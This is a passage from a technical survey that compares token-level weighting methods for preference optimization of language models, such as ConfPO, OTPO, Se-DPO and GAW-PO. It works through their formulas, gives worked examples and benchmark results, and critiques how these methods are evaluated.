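Preference training often improves a model at first, then makes it worse as it moves further from the reference model. Researchers study this problem, called over-optimization, by training many models with different settings and plotting each one's benchmark score against its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ.

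Yoon and colleagues made this comparison for the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For both models, ConfPO scored higher than SimPO at the same distance from the reference, which counts against the idea that ConfPO does better only because it changes the policy less. They attribute this to ConfPO not using any of the permitted change on tokens irrelevant to the preference.

A higher curve doesn't necessarily mean less over-optimization, which is the decline after the peak, because a method can score higher everywhere and still decline just as fast. ConfPO also beats SimPO when each uses its best settings, so the higher curve partly repeats that result. Raw win rates would also overstate ConfPO's advantage on Llama-3-8B, where its answers are much longer. Yoon and colleagues list the effect on over-optimization among the questions that need further study.

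### When low confidence marks a decision

A policy can give a token low probability because it is uncertain about the answer or because there are several good ways to word it. We could tell these cases apart by replacing the token with one of the policy's likely alternatives and having the policy complete the response from there. The choice of token affected the substance of the response if the quality changes, and only the wording if the new response is just as good.

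After "The capital is", the choice between "Canberra" and "Sydney" is clearly a decision. At the start of the response, the policy might give "The", "Canberra" and "Australia's" a probability of about one third each, but all three can begin a correct answer. ConfPO would select that first word too, because one third is well below the average token probability. The comma before a correction is a decision only if the correction makes the answer better or worse.

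Yoon and colleagues illustrate ConfPO with a prompt that asks for five numbers in descending order and then for the first number in the new order. The rejected response wrongly ends with "1", and ConfPO selects this token. It may also select the first digit of "22" but not the second, because the second is easy to predict once the first is there.

ConfPO is worse at correcting confident mistakes. Suppose the policy gives "Sydney" a probability of 95 percent and "Canberra" 3 percent. ConfPO keeps "Canberra" in the preferred response but drops "Sydney" from the rejected one, so the mistake gets no direct penalty. This hardly matters here, because the two words compete for the same position and raising the probability of one lowers that of the other. But in longer responses that diverge early, the preferred response may have no token in the same context as the mistake, and nothing would directly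 lower the mistake's probability.

The source of the responses also affects what a low probability means. For the base models, the training pairs contained text from other language models, so an unlikely token may reflect only another model's style. For the instruct models, the pairs came from sampling the model itself, so an unlikely token may just be the result of chance in sampling.

### Matching tokens across the two responses

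*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* presents OTPO, which favours tokens with a close match in the other response and does not use the policy's confidence. To find the matches, OTPO uses the model's last-layer hidden states to compute the distance $M_{ij}$ between each token $i$ of the preferred response and each token $j$ of the rejected one.

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods between two sets of places at the lowest cost. Here, the goods are weight and the cost is distance. OTPO assigns an amount $\Gamma_{ij}$ to each pair of tokens, choosing the amounts that minimise

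$$\sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} M_{ij} + \varepsilon_1 \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} \log \Gamma_{ij} + \varepsilon_2 \left[ \text{KL}(r, \mathbf{1}) + \text{KL}(c, \mathbf{1}) \right]$$

where $r_i = \sum_j \Gamma_{ij}$ is the weight of a preferred token and $c_j = \sum_i \Gamma_{ij}$ that of a rejected one. The first term favours close pairs, the second spreads the weight over more pairs, and the third keeps every token's weight near 1, its value in DPO. OTPO then rescales the weights so that each response's total equals the length of the shorter response.

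Take the two-token answers "Canberra." and "Sydney.", with an invented distance of 2 between the cities, 1 between the full stops and 3 between a city and a full stop. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Gamma_{ij} \propto e^{-M_{ij}/\varepsilon_1} (r_i c_j)^{-\varepsilon_2/\varepsilon_1}$$

With $\varepsilon_1 = 1$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.2$, the published settings for UltraFeedback, the solution after rescaling is:

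| | "Sydney" | Full stop, rejected | Weight of the preferred token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Full stop, preferred | 0.17 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Weight of the rejected token | 0.70 | 1.30 | |

The full stops match best, so they get almost twice the weight of the cities. The method is meant for a different case, where both responses give the direct answer in similar words and add different asides. If the closely matched pair were the answer and the other pair an aside, the same distances would give the answer more weight. But the rule uses only distances, so it can't distinguish a shared answer from shared punctuation. When the responses disagree about the answer, it may take weight away from the tokens that decide the preference.

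The example prompt in the paper is a question about the capital of France, and both responses name Paris. "Paris" has the highest weight in the rejected response (1.13). In the preferred response, its weight is 1.24, which is lower than the weights of the comma after it (1.28) and the opening "The" (1.48).

### How much the matching adds

On AlpacaEval 2, OTPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 48.1 percent with DPO to 53.4 percent. An ablation separates the method's matching from its use of equal total weight for both responses.

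| Weights | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.1% | 51.5% |
| Equal total for both responses, no matching | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| Equal total and matching (OTPO) | 53.4% | 47.6% |
| Matching, but each response's total is its own length | 48.5% | 52.1% |

Giving the two responses the same total weight accounts for about 85 percent of OTPO's length-controlled gain. Matching adds 0.8 points when the totals are equal and 0.4 when they are not. Most of OTPO's benefit on this benchmark therefore comes from correcting for length, much as SimPO's averaging does, rather than from choosing among tokens. The models trained with equal totals gave answers about 17 percent shorter than DPO's.

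Two human experts also compared the trained models with the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 50 questions. They preferred OTPO's answers to the original model's in 62 and 64 percent of cases, and DPO's in 46 and 50 percent. With so few questions, each figure has a sampling error of about seven points. Training with OTPO on UltraFeedback prompts lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 75.6 to 70.5 percent, while DPO lowered it only to 75.0. OTPO caused no such loss when the prompts came from HelpSteer2, a smaller dataset.

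If Yuan and colleagues are right that shared words after a difference lower the preferred response's probability, giving those words extra weight could lower it further. AAO, another method from 2025, instead reduces the weight of tokens that have a close match in the other response. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that it compares tokens without their context, so a wrong "2" in a calculation counts as shared if a correct "2" occurs anywhere in the preferred response. When they trained Olmo-3-7B with AAO, the model averaged 40.5 percent over their eleven benchmarks, compared with 41.0 percent for DPO. This may understate AAO's performance, because they fixed two thresholds that it normally learns.

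### Masks learned from the loss

SparsePO, the method of Christopoulou and colleagues, learns its masks during preference training instead of using a fixed formula for importance. The masks control how strongly each token counts in the comparison with the reference model. Zhao and colleagues describe them as driven by the loss, with some additional parameters but no outside model. In the simplest version, a weight $w_t$ multiplies the log-ratio $a_t$ of a preferred token. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is then $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,a_t$, so training raises the weights of preferred tokens with positive log-ratios and lowers the weights of those with negative ones. In the original Canberra example, it would raise the weight of "Canberra" (log-ratio 0.8) most and lower that of the preferred "Sydney" (log-ratio -0.1). The mask can therefore lower the loss by favouring tokens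 on which the policy has already moved in the right direction, without the policy learning anything new.

Se-DPO, which Zhao and colleagues released in August 2026, also learns its weights through the loss, but computes them from only two numbers for each token. One is the absolute value of the log-ratio times $\beta$. The other is the reference model's entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability across many possible next tokens. A small network with 16 hidden units takes these numbers as input. Se-DPO divides the network's outputs by their average within each response, so the weights average 1, and uses them in the DPO margin. It uses plain DPO for the first 4 percent of training because the log-ratios all start at zero.

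A short calculation motivates the two inputs. Suppose each measured token reward is the true reward $r_t^*$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. We want weights $c_t$ that keep the noise in the margin, $\sum_t c_t^2 \sigma_t^2$, as small as possible while the total signal $\sum_t c_t |r_t^*|$ stays fixed. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the condition for each token is $2 c_t \sigma_t^2 = \lambda |r_t^*|$, so

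$$c_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Suppose "Canberra" has a true reward of 0.8 with a noise variance of 0.4, and the comma has a true reward of 0.4 with a noise variance of 0.1. The comma gets twice the weight of "Canberra" despite its smaller reward, because that reward is more reliable.

The true rewards and the noise are unknown, so Zhao and colleagues use the log-ratio's size in place of the reward and entropy in place of the noise. To check whether entropy tracks noise, they measured how much each token's reward varied across checkpoints from the second half of training. This variation had a rank correlation of 0.86 with entropy. But it includes real learning as well as noise, and a token's probability has more room to change where the reference model is unsure. Their formula treats uncertain positions as unreliable, whereas ConfPO treats unlikely tokens, which often occur at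 such positions, as the most informative.

The network can also lower the loss through shortcuts. For a pair with a positive margin, it could make all the weights larger. Zhao and colleagues rescale the weights out of concern that the network could shrink them all to zero, but that would raise the loss for such a pair to $\log 2$. Fixing the average weight at 1 prevents both, but the network can still lower the loss by shifting weight to tokens whose log-ratios already agree with the labels.

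### The drift of token importance

Zhao and colleagues first observed the changing log-ratios in an ordinary DPO run. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 examples and tracked 200 other examples across 15 checkpoints. They report a 56 percent overlap between the tokens with the largest absolute log-ratios early in training and those with the largest late in training. The lower figure of 33.6 percent mentioned earlier is the overlap for Se-DPO's learned weights, which also depend on entropy.

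A mask from early in such a run would soon be out of date. What this means for fixed masks in general depends on why the ranking changes:

- If the early log-ratios are mostly noise, a developer can wait until they settle and then fix the mask. SePO and TGDPO do something similar by taking their scores from a model that has already finished DPO.
- If the policy learns some tokens first and others only become useful later, any fixed mask will be wrong for part of the training, even one from a finished model.

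The findings fit both explanations. The rankings settle gradually, which suggests that the early ones were noisy. They also concern only the model's estimates, since an annotator's reason for preferring a response doesn't change while the policy trains. A frequency mask doesn't use these estimates, so the drift isn't evidence for or against its effectiveness.

The large gap between fixed and changing weights in the Se-DPO experiments is weaker evidence for the second explanation than its size suggests, because the fixed weights came from the end of the warm-up, after only 4 percent of training, when the log-ratios were least reliable. A fairer comparison would take the weights from a finished run, freeze them and train a new policy. TGDPO comes close to this, but its weights on the same model were nearly uniform, so it is a poor test.

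Se-DPO's lead over DPO and TGDPO remains after controlling for answer length. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ArmoRM rankings, its answers were about 20 percent longer than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was 47.4 percent, compared with 38.2 percent for DPO and 40.1 percent for TGDPO. The method adds only 7 percent to the training time of a 3-billion-parameter model.

The fall on MT-Bench remains a concern. With PairRM rankings, the Se-DPO model scored above 9 in writing, roleplay, science and humanities, but only 4.5 in reasoning, 4.6 in coding and 3.9 in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low average to these three categories but don't report DPO's scores by category, so it isn't clear how much of the weakness was there already.

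### Gradients as token weights

TI-DPO estimates each token's importance from how strongly the output depends on it. As Dutulescu and colleagues describe it, the method computes a gradient with respect to the token's input vector and measures the gradient's length. It mixes this with a Gaussian prior, a bell curve over positions whose standard deviation is a quarter of the response's length. If the curve peaks in the middle, the first and last tokens are two standard deviations away and get only about 14 percent of the peak value, although Qi and colleagues found that DPO changes predictions most at the start. A gradient's length has no sign, so it doesn't show whether training on a token will help or harm. Olmo-3-7B averaged 40.9 percent with TI-DPO, about the same as with DPO, but the version of TI-DPO tested lacked one of the method's loss terms.

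GAW-PO, which Dutulescu and colleagues released in October 2026, uses the direction of the gradient. It looks for tokens in the rejected response that the model also needs in order to write the preferred one. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of a rejected token's log-probability, $g_{\text{pair}}$ the combined gradient of the preferred response in the same pair, and $g_{\text{all}}$ the average of these combined gradients over the whole dataset. The score and weight of the token are

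$$s_t = \max\left(\langle g_t, g_{\text{pair}} \rangle, \langle g_t, g_{\text{all}} \rangle\right), \qquad w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_k |s_k|}\right)$$

A high score means that lowering the token's probability would also work against preferred responses, so the token gets a lower weight. These weights multiply the log-ratios of the rejected response in the DPO margin, while every preferred token keeps a weight of 1.

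Calculating the scores from the gradients of all 7 billion model parameters would take too much compute, so Dutulescu and colleagues attach about 160 million extra parameters and use only their gradients. Scoring the training data still took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a full training run, but a developer can reuse the scores in later runs. The token weights stay fixed during training, so they too will become outdated if the gradients' directions drift as much as the log-ratios do.

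### Protecting tokens on the rejected side

In a hypothetical model with two parameters, the preferred response has gradient (2, 0), and the rejected response contains a useful token with gradient (3, 0) and a mistake with gradient (-0.5, 3). Their inner products with the preferred response's gradient are 6 and -1. If we ignore the dataset average, GAW-PO gives the useful token a weight of $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ and the mistake a weight of $\sigma(1/6) = 0.54$. The next table shows the approximate changes in log-probability after a small step, with $C = 0.1$ as in the earlier example of gradient entanglement.

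| Weights of the rejected tokens | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (DPO) | -0.10 | -1.03 |
| 0.41 and 0.41 | +0.20 | -0.12 |
| 0.27 and 0.54 (GAW-PO) | +0.29 | -0.12 |

GAW-PO makes the preferred response gain probability instead of losing it, without choosing among that response's tokens. But reducing both rejected weights equally achieves most of this effect.

This is also what happened in the experiment on Olmo-3-7B with a very small $\beta$, where equal weights of 0.489 recovered much of the stability. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ again be the gradients of the whole preferred and rejected responses. With equal weights, the update direction is

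$$g_w - 0.489\, g_l = 0.489\,(g_w - g_l) + 0.511\, g_w$$

About half of it is ordinary DPO, and the other half only raises the probability of the preferred response. That increase, which training on the preferred response alone would also produce, helps explain why DPO collapsed while the weighted versions did not.

GAW-PO's formula limits how selective it can be. The ratio $|s_t|/\max_k |s_k|$ is at most 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Even the token that conflicts most with the preferred response gets less than three quarters of the penalty it would get under DPO, and less than three times the penalty of the most useful token.

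The weights in the published examples follow the content. In one pair, the prompt asks for a data structure and no other text, but the rejected response puts the data inside a code block. The marker that opens the block gets a high weight, and the one that closes it gets a lower weight because it follows from the first. Correctly copied drug names get low weights. In another pair, where the prompt has no such instruction, the same opening marker gets a low weight.

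It is less clear how much this selection improves the model. In the test with small $\beta$, GAW-PO led equal weights by two points on average, but more than half of that lead came from HumanEval+, a programming test on which GAW-PO scored 75.4 percent and equal weights scored 62.4. On the other ten benchmarks, its average lead was one point. A variant of GAW-PO with two dataset-wide directions instead of one scored 63.0 percent on HumanEval+, while a variant with four scored 75.6. Because similar selectors can differ by more than twelve points on this benchmark, a high score on it is weak evidence for any one of them.

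With the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 42.0 percent, one point more than DPO and 0.7 more than TIS-DPO. However, Dutulescu and colleagues trained it with a learning rate at least twice that of any other method and five times DPO's. When they gave DPO and GAW-PO the same learning rate and varied $\beta$, the two performed similarly at larger values. DPO did best at about 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that, while GAW-PO kept improving as $\beta$ fell to 0.002, the smallest value tested, where it beat DPO's best result.

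In the Canberra pair, "The capital is" has the same gradient in both responses, so GAW-PO would probably treat it as useful and reduce its penalty in the rejected response. This reduction is unnecessary in plain DPO, because the opening's two gradients cancel exactly. If GAW-PO gives the opening a weight of 0.3 in the rejected response and 1 in the preferred response, the net coefficient is 0.7, and training raises the opening's probability, which is less harmful than lowering it.

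## How accurately selectors find the tokens that matter

A selector can be accurate in two senses. It may pick the tokens that made one response better than the other, or it may pick tokens whose reinforcement produces a better model. Researchers often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other, but a selector can be accurate in only one of these senses.

If a selector correctly picks "Canberra" as the reason for the preference, but the policy already gives it a probability of 99 percent, reinforcing it changes almost nothing. A selector can also pick the wrong tokens and still improve the model, for instance because its weights happen to correct for response length.

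### The missing ground truth

To measure the first kind of accuracy, we need a list of the tokens that mattered. Preference data don't contain one because annotators compare whole responses. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't solve this, because different token rewards can produce the same preferences. Annotators could mark the important words, but they would first have to agree on what counts as important.

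The Canberra pair shows how much that matters. The next table gives each selector's precision in the preferred response, meaning the share of the tokens it keeps that are on the list of important ones. The frequency mask keeps "capital", "Canberra", "not" and "Sydney". SePO, set to keep a quarter of the tokens, keeps "Canberra" and the comma, and ConfPO keeps those two and "not".

| Tokens that count as important | Frequency mask | SePO | ConfPO |
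|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| "Canberra", "not", "Sydney" | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| "Canberra", comma, "not", "Sydney" | 75% | 100% | 100% |

An annotator who considers the correction to be padding would use the first list, and one who values it would use the second. The third list also includes the comma, without which the policy could not have generated the correction. SePO is the most precise selector on the first list and the least precise on the second.

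Researchers have no true list of the tokens that matter, so they have evaluated selectors using another model's judgments, printed examples, errors they planted themselves, and the benchmark scores of the trained models.

### Agreement with GPT-4

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true token weights to compare theirs with, so they prompted GPT-4 to identify the words that made a response to a question harmless. They then ranked the weights TIS-DPO gave those words among the weights of all the tokens in the response. The last column repeats the share of safe answers after training LLaMA2-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF.

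| Variant | Average weight of named words | Average rank percentile | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO(D) | 0.947 | 88.3% | 96.7% |
| TIS-DPO(S) | 0.882 | 77.8% | 89.6% |
| TIS-DPO(P) | 0.515 | 69.1% | 75.9% |

A percentile of 88.3 means that the average named word outranks about 88 percent of the tokens in its response. Random weights would give a percentile of 50, but a simple frequency list might do much better. Saini and colleagues' frequent types make up 36 to 41 percent of the tokens in UltraFeedback responses. If a rule ranked all of these last and the rest in random order, and GPT-4 never named any of them, the named words would average a percentile of about 70. TIS-DPO(P), the version that only uses prompts, does no better than that, but the two versions with trained models do.

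The average weights are harder to interpret. Under the published formula, no token in a preferred response can have a weight below 0.61, yet the named words average 0.515 with TIS-DPO(P), so the figures must use a different scale or include rejected responses. Without the average over all tokens for comparison, the figures also don't show whether the named words have unusual weights.

Liu and colleagues remark that GPT-4's list tends to have high precision but lower recall, meaning that the words it names are usually important but it misses others. They therefore check only whether the named words have high weights. The remark is plausible, but they give no figures for it, and nobody could calculate precision or recall without a true list of the important words. The check also doesn't show what else ranks highly. In a 100-token response, about twelve tokens rank above the average named word,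 and these could be important words that GPT-4 missed or noise.

Another weakness is the prompt's worked example, a refusal to help a company use hacked customer data. The words labelled "harmless" in it are "unethical", "use", "any", "better" and "addressed". "Unethical" is an obvious choice, but "any" and "addressed" are odd, and the list omits "consent" and "permission", which also occur in the response. GPT-4 may have copied this pattern.

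The three variants rank in the same order on agreement with GPT-4 and on safety after training. This suggests that the two go together, although the rankings of three variants would match by chance one time in six. Another experiment suggests a looser connection. Because TIS-DPO's weights rise towards the end of long responses, Liu and colleagues tried multiplying each weight by 0.995 for every token before it, which halves the weight of the 140th token. The share of safe answers rose only from 96.7 to 97.9 percent. If the rising trend was an error, it did little harm, though the correction was mild for short responses.

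### Printed examples

Many papers print a few responses with the token weights shown in colour. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026), which weights tokens in reinforcement learning, shows four excerpts. In one, the response changes "Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece", and the word "accurately" in "or more accurately" gets a very high weight. This weight is defensible because the word introduces the correction, but a high weight on "Ancient" would be equally defensible.

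Zhao and colleagues inspected Se-DPO's weights in the same way. In code, instructions and variable names tended to get more weight than comment markers. In poems, line breaks sometimes got high weights. They attribute this to the structure that line breaks provide, but elsewhere they treat high values on line breaks as noise from early training. Both explanations may be right, but someone who has already seen the weights can find a reason for almost any of them. They also report that the tokens with the highest weights contribute a larger share of the total reward. This is nearly automatic, because the network that sets the weights takes the size of each token's log-ratio as an input.

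Examples can also reveal a method's weaknesses. In a pair of responses from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, DPO gave lower token rewards to several wrong tokens, such as "13", but missed subtler differences. The paper's proposed variant, DPO-BMC, gave high rewards to "descending order". As further support, the paper reports a reward accuracy of 73.6 percent for DPO-BMC, meaning that the preferred response got the higher total reward in that share of held-out pairs. But the preferred response can get the higher total even if the reward is divided wrongly among the tokens. Reward accuracy doesn't guarantee a better model either, as Yoon and colleagues found when they trained only on likely tokens.

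### Planted errors and swapped words

A planted error provides something closer to ground truth because the researcher knows where it is. The best-known example is in *From r to Q*, which changes a job offer in a summary from 38k for an entry-level position to 250k for a management position. Both errors stood out in the token scores from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, even though the second was scored with the first already in its context.

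The test shows the scores as colours rather than numbers, and *From r to Q* itself says a larger study is needed. The test also has no harmless edit for comparison. If replacing "great company" with "good company" changed the scores as much as the false salary did, the test would only show that the scores react to any edit. The planted errors are also obvious, whereas many real preferences depend on tone or completeness, which can't be traced to a single token.

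Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, put a number on a similar test. They wanted to write statements that a group of people could accept, and used language models prompted with each person's views to score the tokens. Their test compares Llama 3.1 8B with a short user profile in its prompt to the same model with an empty profile. For a token $y_j$ in a text $X$, the score is

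$$\Delta_j(X) = \log \pi_{\text{profile}}(y_j \mid y_{<j}) - \log \pi_{\text{empty}}(y_j \mid y_{<j})$$

They then swap one concept so that $X_1$ conflicts with the profile and $X_2$ fits it, and compute $D_j = |\Delta_j(X_1) - \Delta_j(X_2)|$ at each position. A Z-score measures how many standard deviations $D_j$ is above the average for the text.

| Profile | Swapped words | Z-score |
|---|---|---|
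| Morning | spaghetti / pancakes | 4.26 |
| Vegetarian | chicken / tofu | 2.69 |
| Lives in a cold climate | beach / mountains | 1.78 |
| Lives in a cold climate | surf / ski | 3.31 |
| Favours stricter gun laws | less / more (strict) | 2.09 |

In every example, the largest changes occurred at the swapped words. This is partly built into the test, because only the swapped positions compare two different words. Before the first swap, the texts are identical, so $D_j$ is exactly zero. At later unswapped positions, only the context differs. In addition, Z-scores measure how concentrated the change is rather than how large it is. The spaghetti text has about 24 tokens, so its highest possible Z-score is about 4.8, and even a tiny change would reach it if no other score changed. Swapping a word unrelated to the profile, such as "phone" for "laptop", would show how much of the effect is automatic.

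The absolute value also hides the direction of the change, so a model that preferred spaghetti in the morning could get the same Z-score. Most importantly for token selection, Blair and Larson tested prompted models, not models trained on preferences. Their scores most closely resemble those of TIS-DPO(P), which also compares one model under two prompts and did no better than DPO in its main experiments. So a score can change at the right tokens without being a useful training weight. In a separate test, Blair and Larson compared the prompted model's scores for whole statements with ratings from 42 people and found a correlation they describe as somewhat low.

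Errors are easier to locate in code. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that scores each token's relevance to each of several rewards. In its example, a model writes a database query that reads a table called "telefone", but the table is called "phone". The method runs the model over the response twice more, once with all the information used for grading and once without the database's error message. A token's relevance to the corresponding reward is the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities. The penalty fell mainly on "telefone" and on the selected columns.

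This problem is easier than selecting tokens from preference labels. The error message from SQLite, the database in the example, includes the name of the missing table, so the method receives the location of the mistake. A preference label indicates only that one response is better.

### The largest head-to-head comparison

Most evidence for selectors comes from benchmark scores, which are direct evidence only of the second kind of accuracy. For each of two models, Saini and colleagues compared seven training methods on the same data. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with their stated uncertainties, and win rates on Arena-Hard, where the stated uncertainties are 0.5 to 0.7 points.

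| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 47.80 ± 0.72% | 51.6% | 48.50 ± 0.77% | 32.8% |
| DPO | 49.72 ± 0.65% | 52.1% | 50.43 ± 0.72% | 34.9% |
| TDPO | 49.90 ± 0.71% | 53.0% | 50.00 ± 0.71% | 35.0% |
| SePO | 50.60 ± 0.68% | 52.3% | 50.70 ± 0.69% | 35.1% |
| SparsePO | 51.10 ± 0.63% | 52.6% | 51.40 ± 0.67% | 35.4% |
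| TGDPO | 51.40 ± 0.65% | 52.8% | 52.00 ± 0.64% | 35.2% |
| Frequency-Hard DPO | 52.78 ± 0.46% | 53.4% | 53.06 ± 0.63% | 36.5% |

On AlpacaEval 2, the methods rank in almost the same order for both models, which would be surprising if the differences were only noise. On Arena-Hard with Qwen2.5, however, TDPO ranks second, ahead of three selectors, although it only adds a penalty at each token and doesn't select any.

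Saini and colleagues don't specify what the uncertainties measure. If they are independent standard errors, Frequency-Hard DPO leads DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.8 standard errors for Qwen2.5 and 2.7 for Llama-3. It leads TGDPO by 1.7 and 1.2 standard errors, and SePO leads DPO by less than one on both models. But the true uncertainty may be larger. A plain win rate near 50 percent on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts has a sampling error of about two points, so the reported uncertainties probably measure something narrower, such as variation from repeated grading of the same answers.

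TGDPO's results are as puzzling here as they were in its own paper. Its token weights again hardly differ from 1, assuming that its scorer used the same $\beta$. It also shared DPO's $\beta$ and learning rate, yet it led DPO by about 1.6 points on both models. Perhaps the implementation differed from the original, because the list of settings gives TGDPO a per-token penalty that belongs to TDPO. If the gap instead reflects variation between training runs, Frequency-Hard DPO's lead of 2.6 to 3.1 points is much less reliable than it looks.

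### Who tunes the baselines

Saini and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves. They tried $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for every method except SimPO, for which they tried larger values. DPO did best at the smallest value, 0.01, so a smaller one might have worked better. They ran SePO with 30 percent of the tokens, although Yang and colleagues needed about half for the best results on a 7-billion-parameter model.

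Tuning matters because changing how DPO is trained can change its score by more than most selectors improve it. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, it scored 30.4 percent on Arena-Hard with the best settings, 26.7 percent with $\beta = 0.1$ and 17.9 percent when they trained until the loss stopped falling. Yet researchers often run older methods with settings from earlier work. *TokenRatio*, for example, used $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, TDPO and TIS-DPO, and took the other settings for TDPO and TIS-DPO from their original papers or code. This is a reasonable way to avoid bias, but those settings may not suit a different model or dataset.

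A better test of a selector is how well it performs when other researchers run it. SePO beat DPO by 1.4 to 6.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 in its own paper, but by only 0.9 and 0.3 points in Saini and colleagues' comparison. TGDPO kept more of its lead, which was 1.7 to 6.2 points in its own paper and 1.6 to 1.9 elsewhere, though the figures in its own paper were not length-controlled. TDPO was level with DPO in Saini and colleagues' experiments, but both TDPO and TI-DPO scored far below DPO in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

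Dutulescu and colleagues came closest to a null result. On their eleven benchmarks, TIS-DPO and simplified versions of TI-DPO and AAO scored within half a point of DPO. In the original TIS-DPO paper, the method raised the share of safe answers by 22 points over DPO, so its benefit may be specific to safety. All these comparisons come from groups proposing their own methods, and each group's method outperformed the selectors it was compared with.

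### Selection and effective step size

A selector changes how strongly a model trains as well as which tokens it trains on. Suppose that the log-ratios of the preferred response add up to 100 more than those of the rejected one, and that $\beta$ is 0.01. The margin is 1 and the gate is 0.27. If a frequency mask removes 36 percent of that difference, the margin is 0.64 and the gate 0.35, exactly as if DPO had used all the tokens with a $\beta$ of 0.0064. (The constant $\beta$ in front of the gradient would still differ, but common optimisers largely cancel such constants.)

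Frequency-Hard DPO may therefore have benefited from a lower effective $\beta$ than any that Saini and colleagues tried for DPO. This can't be the whole explanation, since the mask did much worse when it covered more types. But DPO with $\beta$ near 0.006 would be an informative control and would take little compute.

Fixing the total weight doesn't solve the problem. AttentionPO's coefficients average 1 in each response, as in DPO, but vary widely. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0126 for the attention weights within a preferred response, and an average length of 357 tokens. Multiplying the two gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 for the coefficients. If all token gradients were the same length and at right angles to each other, the update would be $\sqrt{1 + 4.5^2} \approx 4.6$ times as long as DPO's at the same gate. Short responses inflate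 this estimate, and optimisers counteract part of the effect, but some of it could remain.

Randomly shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response would be a good control, because it keeps the total weight and how unevenly it is distributed but makes the choice of tokens random. Yoon and colleagues' random masks come close to this, and they did worse than no mask, just as Dutulescu and colleagues' random weights did worse than equal ones. These results show that it matters which tokens a selector picks, but not that the chosen tokens caused the preference, because a selector could also beat random selection by avoiding tokens that are harmful to train on.

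### Answer length and shared biases

Longer answers can also produce a gain that has little to do with selection, and they account for most of ConfPO's raw lead on one model. Saini and colleagues don't give answer lengths in their result tables, so readers can't check how much AlpacaEval 2's length correction changed the scores or whether length affected the MT-Bench scores, which aren't corrected for it.

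A harder problem is that the graders may reward the same features as the model that labelled the data. Saini and colleagues ranked their training pairs with ArmoRM and graded some of the results with FsFairX, both reward models built on Llama 3. GPT-4 graded the original UltraFeedback responses for helpfulness, honesty and other qualities, and related OpenAI models judge most of the chat benchmarks. If the labeller and the grader both rate confident openings highly, a selector that emphasises them will score well whether or not users benefit.

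Every method trained on the same labels picks up this bias, so it partly cancels in a comparison with DPO. It doesn't cancel if one method learns the shared preference more efficiently, as a good selector should. Frequency-Hard DPO may be less affected than most methods by one such preference, for heavy formatting, because its mask drops the asterisks that mark bold text.

Scores are also hard to compare across papers because the papers use different graders. Yoon and colleagues used a different AlpacaEval 2 judging setup from Meng and colleagues because it agrees better with human judgments.

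### Mathematics and code

Saini and colleagues' comparison includes no dedicated test of mathematics or code, which is a large gap because the mask may drop digits. MT-Bench has only ten questions on each, and both SePO and Se-DPO did worse on these than on the other questions. GAW-PO is an exception, as it was tested on a wider set of benchmarks.

Mathematics and code would also allow a better test of the first kind of accuracy, because the result would not depend on GPT-4's opinion or on which tokens look important to a reader. A researcher could change one token in a working program so that it fails, then check whether the selector gives that token the most extreme score. For comparison, the researcher could rename a variable throughout the program, which changes the text but leaves the program working.

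## How selectors behave under noisy labels and faulty scorers

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 20 to 40 percent of the preference labels in commonly used datasets are wrong. Token selection can reduce or increase the damage from these mistakes. It can also introduce new ones, because the model that scores tokens may score them wrongly.

Three kinds of failure need separate treatment:

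- **A flipped label.** The dataset marks "The capital is Sydney." as the preferred response.
- **An error inside a correctly preferred response.** "The capital is Canberra, which dates from 1813." is better than the Sydney answer, but the city dates from 1913. DPO reinforces the wrong date along with the right city.
- **A faulty scorer.** The label is right, but the scorer gives its highest score to a comma.

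Most robustness experiments test only flipped labels, which are easy to produce by swapping responses. If an answer gives the wrong date for Canberra's founding, a frequency count does not help. ConfPO keeps the tokens the policy finds unlikely, so it might even select the wrong date if the policy has learned the right one. A scorer or judge that has the correct date could reduce the weight of the wrong one, while a pair-level method could only keep or discount the whole answer.

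### Two models of label noise

Zhu, Wei and colleagues take two noise models from *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025). In the simpler one, every label has the same probability $\epsilon$ of being flipped. In the other, close comparisons go wrong more often. If $r^*$ is the true reward, the flip probability is

$$\eta = 1 - \sigma\left(\alpha \left[ r^*(x, y^w) - r^*(x, y^l) \right]\right)$$

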